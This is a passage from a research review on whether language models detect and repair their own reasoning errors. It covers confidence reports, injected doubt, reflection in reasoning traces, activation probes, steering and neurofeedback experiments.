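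A model that recovers from a planted error may have ignored the chain of thought and solved the problem again from the question, so recovery doesn't prove that it detected the error. To distinguish these two explanations, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a condition that hides the question. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) disturbed models' chains at fixed points in seven ways and had the same model resume each chain. Both errors and changes of style could impair recovery.

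*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether recent reasoning models can tell when someone has edited their chain of thought. The models were only slightly accurate, and they struggled to identify what had changed. They were about as good at detecting edits to other models' chains as to their own, which is evidence against models having special access to their own reasoning. However, a model that fails to notice an edit can still notice an arithmetic error.

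Rechecking still hurts performance on some tasks. *RiskCueBench* (2026) tested models that predict danger from the early part of a video. Accuracy was 15 to 26 percentage points lower when models self-corrected. They either failed to fix a wrong first impression or replaced a right one with speculation. They may also have second-guessed themselves more on difficult videos, which would account for some of the difference. In mathematics a model can recompute a step, but generating more text doesn't supply evidence that was missing from the video.

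### Confidence at the moment of an error

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) separates detection from repair in the most detail. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters attempted school and competition mathematics problems eight times each, for 15,200 attempts in all. After every step, the model stated two percentages, one for its confidence in that step and one for its confidence that everything so far was right. Theron then kept only the problems that a model solved between 15 and 85 percent of the time, so that a failure wouldn't simply mean the problem was too hard for it.

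Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, located the first error in each solution. It had the correct solution but not the stated percentages. In a check on 200 other solutions with human labels, it identified the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and correctly classified 97 of 100 error-free ones. Theron checked 30 of the experiment's solutions by hand and agreed with it on 28. These results suggest that the early finding about error location no longer holds for the strongest models, at least when they read another model's work and have the correct solution.

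The judge found errors in 2,017 solutions. At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence that the solution was correct so far ranged from 95.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9 percent for Phi-4. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7 percent of first errors in Llama-3.1-8B and at no more than 1.6 percent in the other three models. Even Llama's drops were weak evidence of an error, because its confidence also fell that much at 4.1 percent of comparable correct steps.

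Theron measured how well the models' confidence percentages separated sound steps from steps at or after the first error. It compared only steps at the same position in a solution, because later steps are more likely to follow an error. The AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561, close to chance. Across all steps, a rule based only on the step number scored 0.69 to 0.74, better than any model's confidence.

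The percentages were also inconsistent, because the models gave nearly the same figure for the whole solution as for the latest step. A model that is 95 percent sure of each of ten steps, given that the earlier ones are right, should be only about 60 percent sure of all ten.

The stated percentages didn't work as monitoring, but the networks' activations may still have distinguished right steps from wrong ones. A model that writes 100 percent after nearly every step will have an AUROC of about 0.5 whatever its activations contain, and Theron didn't compare the percentages with token probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones better in other studies. Theron leaves three explanations open. Writing a step may make the model continue as if it were true, the model may be unable to check the step, or it may have a signal that doesn't affect the percentage it writes. Showing a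 model its own unfinished solution in a fresh prompt would help distinguish these explanations, but Theron didn't run that test.

### Doubt that someone else supplies

In the second part of the experiment, Theron cut solutions off right after the first wrong step, replaced the model's percentages with 95, 50 or 10 percent, and had the model continue. In another condition, Theron kept the model's percentages and added a statement that the step contained an error. Theron also cut solutions off after sound steps and replaced the percentages with 95 or 10 percent. The model wrote 27,568 continuations in total. The table gives the percentage that ended in a right answer.

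| Model | Wrong step, 95% tag | Wrong step, 10% tag | Wrong step, told of the error | Sound step, 95% tag | Sound step, 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

The 10 percent tag led to a correction rate 3.7 to 22.5 points higher than the 95 percent tag did. Both tags have the same format, so the number itself must have influenced what followed. The text can therefore carry a signal from monitoring to control, even though these models didn't produce a useful one themselves.

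But the tag made them reconsider sound steps almost as readily as wrong ones. One version of the prompt also told the models to re-examine their work whenever their confidence was below 50 percent. With the 10 percent tag, Llama then wrote words such as "wait" or "recalculate" in 92.3 percent of continuations from wrong steps and 91.7 percent of those from sound steps. Its accuracy when continuing from sound steps fell from 76.2 to 53.4 percent, the largest drop in the study. If Llama could judge a step on re-examination, it should have kept far more of the sound ones.

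Theron concludes that detection is the bottleneck. The evidence for poor detection is strong, but repair was also poor. Even when told which step was wrong, the models recovered in only 13 to 43 percent of continuations, similar to the 18 to 44 percent in Tyen and colleagues' test with PaLM 2. Their ordinary attempts at the same pool of problems were right 42 to 61 percent of the time. This comparison is rough because harder problems may have contributed more of the wrong steps, but it suggests that discarding the solution and starting again may work better than warning the model and leaving the error in its context.

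The four models date from 2024 and have no reasoning training, and Theron cautions against extending the results to much larger models or to reasoning models. Tsui's results support that caution. The Phi-4 figures also rest on only 25 problems, and all the tasks were mathematical, with a definite first error to find. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) applies the distinction between detection and recovery to agents that use tools, and notes that methods such as Self-Refine assume that something has already identified the problem.

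### How often must a detector be right?

Planted doubt helps after wrong steps and hurts after sound ones, so its value depends on where it lands. Suppose that a detector in the harness flags steps, and that the software adds a 10 percent tag to each flagged step. Let $p$ be the detector's precision, the fraction of its flags that fall on wrong steps. If doubt gains $g$ after a wrong step and loses $l$ after a sound one, the average change per flag is

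$$pg-(1-p)l$$

This is positive when $pg+pl>l$, which gives

$$p>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

For Llama without the extra instruction, $g$ is 20.8 − 10.6 = 10.2 points and $l$ is 81.8 − 68.8 = 13.0 points. The break-even precision is 13.0/23.2, or 56 percent. If 50 of 100 flags are right, the tags add about 5.1 correct answers and remove 6.5. If 70 are right, they add 7.1 and remove 3.9.

That requirement is hard to meet when errors are rare. If one step in ten is wrong, a detector that catches 80 percent of the wrong steps must flag no more than about 7 percent of the sound ones, or the tags do net harm. Llama's own drops in confidence would fall far short. Theron measured these drops at 8.7 percent of errors and 4.1 percent of comparable sound steps. At those rates, only about 19 percent of the flags would mark actual errors.

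Two of Theron's choices affect these figures. The first is using the 95 percent tag as the baseline. In practice, an operator would otherwise leave the model's own percentages in place, and with those Llama corrected 13.4 percent of its errors, compared with 10.6 percent with the tag. Against that baseline, the gain shrinks to 7.4 points and the break-even precision rises to about 64 percent, assuming that sound steps do as well with the model's own percentages as with the 95 percent tag.

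The other concerns repeated false alarms. A detector that flags 5 percent of sound steps has a 22.6 percent chance of at least one false alarm before an error at the sixth step. Theron counts this as a loss of 22.6 points, but a false alarm often leaves the final answer intact. At Llama's rate of 13 points per false alarm, the loss would be closer to 3 points.

The threshold also varies widely between models. Without the instruction to re-examine doubtful work, it is 36 percent for Qwen, 45 for Phi-4 and 67 for Mistral. With it, the threshold falls to 28 percent for Qwen but rises to 81 for Mistral, which rarely repairs an error and often abandons sound work. A detector that is right 60 percent of the time would therefore improve Qwen's results and make Mistral's worse.

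## What reasoning traces show about reflection

Experimenters can insert a doubt to see how a model responds, but reasoning models also write many doubts of their own. Their chains of thought, or reasoning traces, are full of phrases such as "wait, let me check", followed by text that looks like checking. This text is evidence about written evaluation and control. To use it, researchers have to decide what counts as reflection and then test whether it improves the answer.

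### Dividing and labeling a trace

The simplest way to find reflection in a trace is to search for set phrases. *ReFIne* (2025) splits each trace at blank lines and counts a block as reflection if it opens with a cue such as "Wait," or "Let me double-check". About 8 to 14 percent of blocks meet this criterion. The method takes little compute, but it misses checks that start without a cue and counts blocks that open with "Hmm" even when no check follows.

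Another approach is to have a second language model read each step and apply a written rule. Under the rule in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a step counts only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning, as in "I may have made a mistake". In the pencil problem, "17 × 24 is 340 + 68, which is 408" would not count, even though it corrects the error.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) divided traces into larger units. They found that DeepSeek-R1 usually restates the problem, reaches a first answer in a "bloom" cycle, reconsiders it in "reconstruction" cycles, and announces a final decision. They had GPT-4o label 400 traces this way, guided by human-annotated examples, and inspected its labels.

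The reliability of such labels varies. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Percent agreement can mislead when a behavior is rare. If 3 traces in 100 contain a change of strategy, a judge that never reports one agrees with people 97 percent of the time but has a kappa of 0. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), GPT-4o labeled changes of strategy with a kappa of 0.79 against the majority view of human labelers. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), which sorts traces by type of reasoning, reports kappas from 0.60 for "logical affirmation" to 1.00 for "no reasoning".

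Counts from different studies may not be comparable, even when agreement within each study is good. Even d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's own figures differ. They report that DeepSeek-R1's rate of strategy changes on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, was no more than 0.25 percent in one analysis and 4.96 percent in another.

### After the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) identifies reflections by candidate answers instead of cue words. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, read each trace line by line and marked every line that gave a candidate answer. The text between one candidate and the next counted as a reflection. Software then compared each candidate with the answer key to see whether the reflection had changed a wrong answer into a right one, changed a right answer into a wrong one, or left the answer as it was.

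Kang and colleagues applied this to eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 traces from each on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. They report that the text after the first answer used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens, although the averages in their appendix work out to 15 to 41 percent. This text raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the model that gained most.

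| Problem set | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Candidate answers per trace | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 6.94 | 2,522 | 2,345 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 5.77 | 6,597 | 3,472 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 6.10 | 7,492 | 3,326 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 4.27 | 10,723 | 3,676 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 3.72 | 12,254 | 3,705 |

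The 2 percent figure understates how well reflection works, because most reflections follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. On MATH-500, 7.8 percent of traces began with a wrong answer, and the gain of 5.2 points equals two thirds of that share. On AIME 2024, whose problems are much harder, the gain equals only about 2 percent of the wrong first answers. Across eight models and five problem sets, the final answers were less accurate than the first ones in only 3 of 40 cases. Prompted reviews did worse in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where they never raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

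Errors by the extractor could distort these figures in either direction. People judged 94 percent of 426 candidates to be correctly extracted. If some of the other 6 percent were intermediate results, ordinary progress toward an answer would look like a correction, and on MATH-500 that could explain much of the gain. The extractor was also instructed to record an answer again each time the model restated it, so some of the "reflections" that changed nothing may have been repetition without any checking.

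A more serious limitation is that the method misses every correction made before the first candidate answer. A model that writes 398 and changes it to 408 before dividing has corrected itself, but its only candidate is 45. On the AIME problems, Qwen3-8B wrote about three quarters of its tokens before it reached a candidate, so the analysis excludes most of the text in which it could have corrected an error.

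The same limitation affects the finding that models reflect more on easier problems. Six of the eight models gave more candidate answers on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024, and Kang and colleagues conclude that models match reflection poorly to difficulty. But all eight wrote fewer tokens after the first answer on MATH-500 than on either AIME set. Those six therefore made more frequent but shorter checks on the easier problems, and models may have done more of their checking before the first answer on hard ones.

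### Why traces with more reflection can come from better models

Models trained on long, reflective traces do surprisingly well given how little reflection after the first answer adds. Kang and colleagues investigated why by fine-tuning two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on traces from reasoning models. They took traces that stated the right answer more than six times and cut them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The six resulting training sets had different amounts of reflection but 28 million tokens each.

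With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on six candidates per trace scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on one. More accurate first answers contributed 3.75 points of that gain and later corrections only 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, first answers contributed 2.65 points and later corrections 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections showed the models several ways to solve each problem.

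They also varied the share of training traces in which a reflection fixed a wrong answer, from none to all. The probability that a wrong candidate answer would lead directly to a right one stayed between 3.6 and 5.9 percent, with no upward trend. Training on more examples of successful correction therefore didn't make the models better at correcting themselves. A model can reflect heavily and be highly accurate even if the reflection does little to improve its answers during inference.

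### When later solutions are worse

A model that keeps reasoning after reaching a correct answer can also replace it with a wrong one. Marjanović and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 counting the ways to seat eight people at a round table when three of them want to sit together. The model found the correct answer, 720, then tried fixing one person's seat and got 240. It kept comparing the two methods and arrived at 480 in its twentieth cycle of reconsideration.

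Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoE* ("forest of errors") that this is typical. They compared the first full solution in a trace with the alternatives after it, leaving out cases where both were right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, both were wrong in 79.1 percent of the remaining cases. In 15.5 percent, the first solution was right and the alternative was wrong, and in 5.4 percent the reverse was true. Because cases with two right solutions were left out, the 15.5 percent isn't the share of right first solutions that were followed by a wrong alternative.

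This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, who found that the same model gained 2.9 points on the same problems after its first answer. The results probably differ partly because Kang and colleagues looked at the final answer. A model can write a wrong alternative, compare it with its first solution and return to the first, in which case control has worked even though the later solution is worse.

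Jiang and colleagues also grouped linked errors into trees, in which one mistake leads to others. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first solutions contained 3.9 trees on average and its later ones 5.6. They attribute the increase to errors accumulating as a trace gets longer. But problem difficulty could also explain it, if models write more alternative solutions to problems on which they make more mistakes. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) extracts the answer at successive points in each trace to distinguish superfluous text from text in which the model loses a correct answer. Logical and visual errors caused most of these losses, and arithmetic slips caused few.

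In *FoE*, Jiang and colleagues took errors from the first fifth of a trace and inserted a warning that something was wrong, either during the first solution or during a later one. Qwen3-8B corrected the error 67.1 percent of the time when the warning came during the first solution. When it came during a later solution, the model made a "fake correction" 64.2 percent of the time, changing the wording but keeping the faulty logic, and refused to correct the error another 31.1 percent of the time. Warnings in later solutions also come long after the error, when much more text depends on it, so that distance may be the real cause of the difference.

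### Checking too much and too little

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces check their work where checking is useful. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, the models tended to write long traces full of backtracking, and they did better when they answered directly. On sums in an unfamiliar base, such as 6 + 3 in base 7 (which is 12), they tended to work straight through without checking. Making them backtrack raised accuracy by up to 60 percent.

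The researchers switched between the two styles by changing the first word of the trace. "Okay" reliably led to backtracking and "To" to a direct solution. Whether these models check their work therefore depends in large part on how the trace opens, before there is any mistake to detect. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's usual style correlated more with irrelevant features of a question's wording than with the structure of the problem.

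Too much checking can also bias a judgment. According to *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), reasoning models asked to detect misinformation wrote many more verification steps than ordinary models and labeled more items as fake. A model that looks for problems in every claim will probably find some, although other differences between the two kinds of model could contribute to the result.

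DeepSeek-R1 often checks the same point repeatedly, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fiber and "half that much" white, and the model must find the total. It gets the answer, 3, and then rechecks what "half that much" means several times, always with the same result. The researchers conclude that reexamining points it has just confirmed "does not indicate faithful process monitoring". A system that tracked its progress would have recorded that the point was settled. They also found more verbatim repetition on harder mathematics problems, though longer texts tend to contain more repetition anyway.

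DeepSeek-R1 also struggled to keep to a token budget stated in its prompt. To comply, it would have to track how much it had written, compare that with the budget and finish in time. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that it can't regulate the length of its own reasoning. Overlong traces could result from failing to track length or from failing to act on it. Asking the model partway through how many tokens it had written would help distinguish the two. The weakness matters because each problem had a range of lengths at which the model did best, and its accuracy fell when the traces ran longer.

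### Removing and adding reflective text

Researchers check whether reflective text affects the answer by removing it, changing it or adding more, as in the test with the warning sentence in the pencil problem.

Kang and colleagues used software to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, removing the text that would have followed. This saved 29.9 percent of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 percent, which raised the rate of wrong answers by a quarter. The text after the first answer therefore improves accuracy somewhat, though part of the drop may have come from the software stopping some traces too early.

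*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaced single reasoning steps with incompatible ones and had the model redo everything after them. Many steps were dispensable, but the test covered only ten questions. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that when the last line of a reasoning chain on a commonsense problem gave a wrong answer that conflicted with the reasoning, the model followed that answer 76 percent of the time. An experiment that alters both a check and the answer after it may therefore show only that the model copies the last answer in its context.

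d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared changes of strategy that models made on their own with reconsideration that the researchers triggered. For a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that they had trained to reason, traces with a spontaneous change were right 14.4 percent of the time on MATH-500, compared with 32.7 percent for the rest. When they adjusted for which problem the model was solving, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8, so more than half of it came from models changing strategy on harder problems. The remaining gap doesn't show that the changes did harm either, since an attempt that is already going badly gives more reason to change course.

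To trigger reconsideration, they ran each problem again and appended "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 answers, or 23.3 percent of those that had been wrong, and spoiled 23,500, or 22.8 percent of those that had been right. It was about as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one, so accuracy rose only because about two thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, reconsideration would hurt any model that was right more than about half the time. The gain was larger where the model's token probabilities showed more uncertainty, so a harness could select those cases for reconsideration.

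Stronger models can benefit too. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of traces on olympiad problems improved the accuracy of both models tested. The traces came from runs with a long, distracting context, which had made the models check less than usual. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), repeated rounds of "Wait" raised the number of correct answers on some problems from none in 20 samples to nearly all, but made no difference or worsened results on others. The text generated after "Wait" may have continued the solution without checking anything.

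By contrast, prompting models to reflect at fixed intervals had almost no effect in *ReFlect* (2026). Over 90 percent of the resulting blocks were formulaic statements that there were no issues. Reflection changed the answer in 1 of 60 runs with a Qwen model and in none of 60 with a Llama model. The effect of reflection seems to depend on whether the model reworks the problem after the phrase, and a model can report no issues without doing so.

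### A detected error or a learned phrase?

Several findings fit the objection that models merely reproduce phrases such as "wait, let me check" from their training text. Marjanović and colleagues point out that developers filtered DeepSeek-R1's training traces and had people correct some of them, so its apparent habits of thought may partly reflect that selection. The other findings are the effect of the opening word in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments and Theron's finding that, after a 10 percent confidence tag, Llama wrote such phrases about as often when the step was sound as when it was wrong.

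But some reflective language is informative. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares the accuracy of 8,282 traces with and without certain labeled behaviors. Traces that acknowledged uncertainty were correct 13.9 percentage points less often than those that didn't. This is consistent with the model expressing uncertainty more often when its reasoning was going badly, but it may only have been responding to questions that looked hard. Traces with self-correction were 12.4 points more accurate than those without it, while for hypothesis testing the difference was only 1 point. Yet self-correction and hypothesis testing were both more common in traces that justified an answer after the fact than in soundly reasoned ones.

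A learned phrase can also be useful. A model might write "wait" out of habit, without having detected an error, then recompute the product and get 408. The habit would provide control without any earlier monitoring, and comparing 408 with 398 would provide the evaluation. Tsui's experiments with "Wait" fit this description, because the researcher supplied the word and the models did the checking.

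If a model writes "wait" more often after wrong steps than after correct ones, this is evidence of error detection only when the two kinds of steps are similarly difficult and the text doesn't yet contain a visible contradiction. Even then, the difference wouldn't show what in the network produced it, so some researchers examine activations just before a model backtracks.

Reading a trace can also reveal when the written working doesn't support the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classifies 697 traces with wrong answers, and in 434 of them the answer doesn't follow from the visible reasoning. In 57 traces, a number appeared before any counting had begun, and the later "verification" merely confirmed it. The trace can't show where that number came from. In another 140, the model kept verifying until it ran out of tokens. With some commercial models, readers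 see only a paraphrase of the trace, so a "wait" may be the summarizer's wording, and a check that the model performed may be missing.

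## Evidence from inside the network

A model may write "wait" in a reasoning trace because it detected an error or out of habit, and it's often impossible to tell which from the text alone. Researchers therefore also measure and alter the activations that produce the text. They mostly study the residual stream, a long list of numbers that the network keeps for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds its result to it, and the final version determines the probabilities for the next token.

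### Reading, pushing and asking

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The usual kind computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $w$ a set of weights fitted to labeled examples, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For the pencil problem, researchers could collect activations from thousands of written multiplications, label each product right or wrong, and fit $w$. If the probe then classifies new products correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with correctness. But the researchers add the probe themselves, so its success doesn't show that any part of the network reads that information.

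Steering, which Kumaran and colleagues used to change how often Gemma abstained, adds a direction to the activations during generation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\hat{w}$$

The direction $\hat{w}$ is often the probe's $w$ scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. If pushing toward "wrong product" makes the model recalculate a correct product, the direction affects control. This doesn't show that the direction is an error signal, because it might trigger recalculation the way a pasted "Wait" does. A direction that switches backtracking on and off would explain how the network produces backtracking. To connect that direction with error detection, researchers would also have to find that it is more active after wrong steps than after equally difficult correct ones.

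In a test of report, researchers ask the model about a state that they have measured or set. If its answers change with the state, the model can use information about the state at least to describe it. However, the model may have inferred the state from the text in its context.

### Signals of a wrong step

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, compared internal signals with whether individual steps in mathematics solutions were correct. They cite another 2025 study in which a trained linear probe predicted from internal states whether answers were correct. Their framework, AutoMeco, tests signals that need no training. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters solved school problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH-500) and harder problems at university or olympiad level (MinervaMATH).

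Software divided each solution into steps and scored each step in six ways. Four of the scores, such as entropy, use only the token probabilities. The other two, the chain-of-embedding scores, use changes in activations from layer to layer. A process reward model, a separate network trained to grade solution steps, labeled the steps right or wrong. The table shows the AUROC for the entropy score and one chain-of-embedding score.

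| Model and signal | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MinervaMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, entropy | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chain of embedding | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3-8B, entropy | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-8B, chain of embedding | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B, entropy | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B, chain of embedding | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Most of the signals were weaker on harder problems, where a self-check would be most useful. For Qwen on MATH-500, an entropy cutoff loose enough to keep 95 percent of the right steps also keeps 97 percent of the wrong ones. In the earlier model of retries, this checker has $r=0.05$ and $w=0.97$, which add up to more than 1. Retrying the rejected steps would therefore slightly lower accuracy, though a stricter cutoff might do better.

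The signals were also poor at choosing between whole answers. Using them to pick one of Qwen's six solutions to each GSM8K problem gave the right answer 54 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the signal. A majority vote over the six was right 87 percent of the time. The step-level results could look worse than they are because the reward model, itself a 7-billion-parameter model, can make errors.

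Ma and colleagues improved many of the scores by letting later steps count toward earlier ones. The adjusted score of step $i$ is

$$Q_i = s_i + \gamma Q_{i+1}$$

where $s_i$ is the original score and $\gamma$ a discount of at most 1. This raised the AUROC in 68.5 percent of the combinations they tried. Some of the gain may come from position alone. Suppose three steps all score 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Their adjusted scores are 2.44, 1.71 and 0.90, so the first step looks the most reliable although the original scores are equal. Early steps are in fact more often right, as Theron's experiment showed. The adjustment also needs the finished solution, so a model couldn't have used it while writing.

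The paper's title claims that models have "intrinsic" metacognition, but, as in Cacioli's study of token probabilities, software computed every score and the model never had to use one.

### Six states set by the prompt

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) combined probes with steering. They looked for six states: awareness of being evaluated, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, computational effort, the expertise of the audience, and intentionality (whether the task calls for a precise answer or open exploration). For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but different openings. In the pairs for self-assessed capability, one opening describes the model as an experienced mathematician and the other as a small model that often makes mistakes. They then tested whether a probe could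 identify which opening the model had read from the activations at the prompt's last token.

With the best layer chosen for each state, the probes averaged 63 percent accuracy on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85 percent at 14 billion, and about 100 percent at 30 and 235 billion. They averaged 74 percent on Llama-4-Scout.

These figures are less impressive than they look because each prompt's opening determines its label. A probe can therefore score 100 percent by detecting the wording, whether or not the model assesses its own ability. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the probe for effort was already perfect after the first layer. Li and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts by testing the probes on trivia questions that weren't in the training data, and accuracy averaged 81 percent for the Qwen models. But the trivia prompts used the same openings, so a probe that only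 detected wording would have worked on them too.

They also argue that the six states are independent, because the probe directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between any two of them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions, never exceeded 0.25 in absolute value. This is weak evidence, because directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions are close to perpendicular unless something aligns them, and two chosen at random have a cosine of about 0.01. The raw differences between paired activations had much more in common than the probe directions did, with a single shared direction accounting for 68 to 97 percent of their variance.

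In the steering test, pushing the 14-billion-parameter model toward high self-assessed capability raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 25 to 44 percent. Pushing the 30-billion-parameter model along the effort direction shortened its answers by 28 percent and raised accuracy from 81 to 88 percent. If these effects are real, steering a model along a direction linked to a claim about its ability can change how well it solves problems.

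The numbers are not very reliable, though. All four percentages are sixteenths (4, 7, 13 and 14 out of 16), and Li and colleagues used 16 questions in a later steering test. If they used 16 here as well, the gains are three questions and one question. An accuracy of 25 percent is also strangely low, since Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, got over 90 percent of its first answers right on the harder MATH-500. Perhaps many answers hit a length limit. Steering toward "being evaluated" also made two of the models more informal, the opposite of the prediction. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the direction and its behavioral score, but it is hard to see what result would then have counted against the method.

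### Why readable information can go unused

Probes decoded the audience's expertise, one of the six states, almost perfectly in the larger Qwen models, but steering along the corresponding direction changed the behavioral score by less than 0.05. Li and colleagues conclude that the network encodes this state but does not use it.

A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, the first representing a possible error and the second the topic. A later unit that multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 2 gives the same output whatever the error number is. A probe that looks at the first number would still read it perfectly. In general, a unit with weights $v$ computes $v\cdot h$, and a push of $\alpha\hat{w}$ changes the result by

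$$\alpha\,(v\cdot\hat{w})$$

This is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. Training rewards the network for predicting text, which doesn't require every readable pattern to affect a later computation. Some patterns are by-products, such as a representation of the question's topic. A probe can use this representation to predict correctness to some extent, but only because some topics are harder.

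If pushing along a direction has no effect, the network may still use that information, either from a copy stored in another direction or only in other tasks. Li and colleagues steered on school mathematics, where a model has little reason to adapt to its audience. When they pushed along all six directions at once on 16 trivia questions, the audience score of their largest model rose by 0.85, the biggest change in that test. Another of the six directions could have caused the rise, but calling the audience direction "inert" is still too strong.

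### Changing an answer without words

HUGINN-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, reasons in its activations by passing them through the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Because it was trained with varying numbers of passes, its output layers can turn the activations after any pass into answer probabilities. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) used this to track the model's leading answer over 30 passes on 260 four-option questions, each presented with its options in 25 different orders.

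A switch was counted when one option led for at least three passes in a row and another option later did the same and became the final answer. Switches occurred in 32 percent of cases. When asked what starfish are, for example, the model first favored "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". In 72 percent of the switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question.

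Cui and Ye compare the 72 percent with a chance rate of 25 percent. But the abandoned options in their table are all wrong, and the shares of the three wrong options add up to 100 percent, so the chance rate is 33 percent. A better comparison would be how often each wrong option takes an early lead. If the most similar option accounts for 72 percent of all early wrong leads, the model drops it no more readily than the other wrong options.

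Switching seems to help. Of the switches, 52 percent ended at the right answer, and cases with a switch were 34 percent more accurate than cases without one. If the table covers every switch, the model never abandoned a right answer, and switching could only do good. If it omits switches away from right answers, it hides the losses. The model also took 54 percent more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. (The paper also describes this as a 54 percent reduction for the easy questions, but the same figures give a reduction of 35 percent.)

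According to Cui and Ye, the model can "be wrong, notice, and recover". Their data show that it is wrong and recovers, but not that it notices. A simpler explanation is that crude associations between words affect the probabilities in early passes and slower computations outweigh them later, so the second answer overtakes the first without any separate judgment that the first was wrong. To demonstrate such a judgment, researchers would have to find a signal that the leading answer is bad, and show that it appears before support for a better answer builds up. No one has tested whether larger models, or models that reason in text, go through similar switches internally.

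### Neurofeedback

Probes and steering don't ask the model anything. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, borrowed a method from neuroscience that does. In human neurofeedback, a person sees a score computed from their own brain activity and tries to change it. With a language model, the score becomes a label in the prompt:

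1. The researchers choose one direction $w$ in the activations of one layer.
2. They run a sentence through the model, average the activations over its tokens to get $\bar{h}$, and compute $a = w\cdot\bar{h}$.
3. They label the sentence 1 if $a$ is above the median for that direction and 0 if it is below.
4. They put up to 256 labeled sentences into a prompt, which describes the label as a score of the activation of the model's "brain" but doesn't reveal the direction.

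The sentences describe moral or immoral behavior in the first person. The researchers used the direction that best separated the two kinds, along with principal components ranging from the 1st to the 512th. Principal components are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them.

In the reporting task, the model reads a new sentence and predicts its label. There are also two control tasks, in which the prompt tells the model to imitate the behavior of label 1 or label 0. Under explicit control, the model writes a sentence of its own. Under implicit control, the researchers supply a random sentence from the dataset, so the model can't choose suitable words and only the activations can differ. The measure of control is Cohen's $d$:

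$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}_1$ and $\bar{a}_0$ are the average values of $a$ when the model imitates each label, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. The team swapped the two labels in half the runs so that a bias toward the digit 1 couldn't produce an effect.

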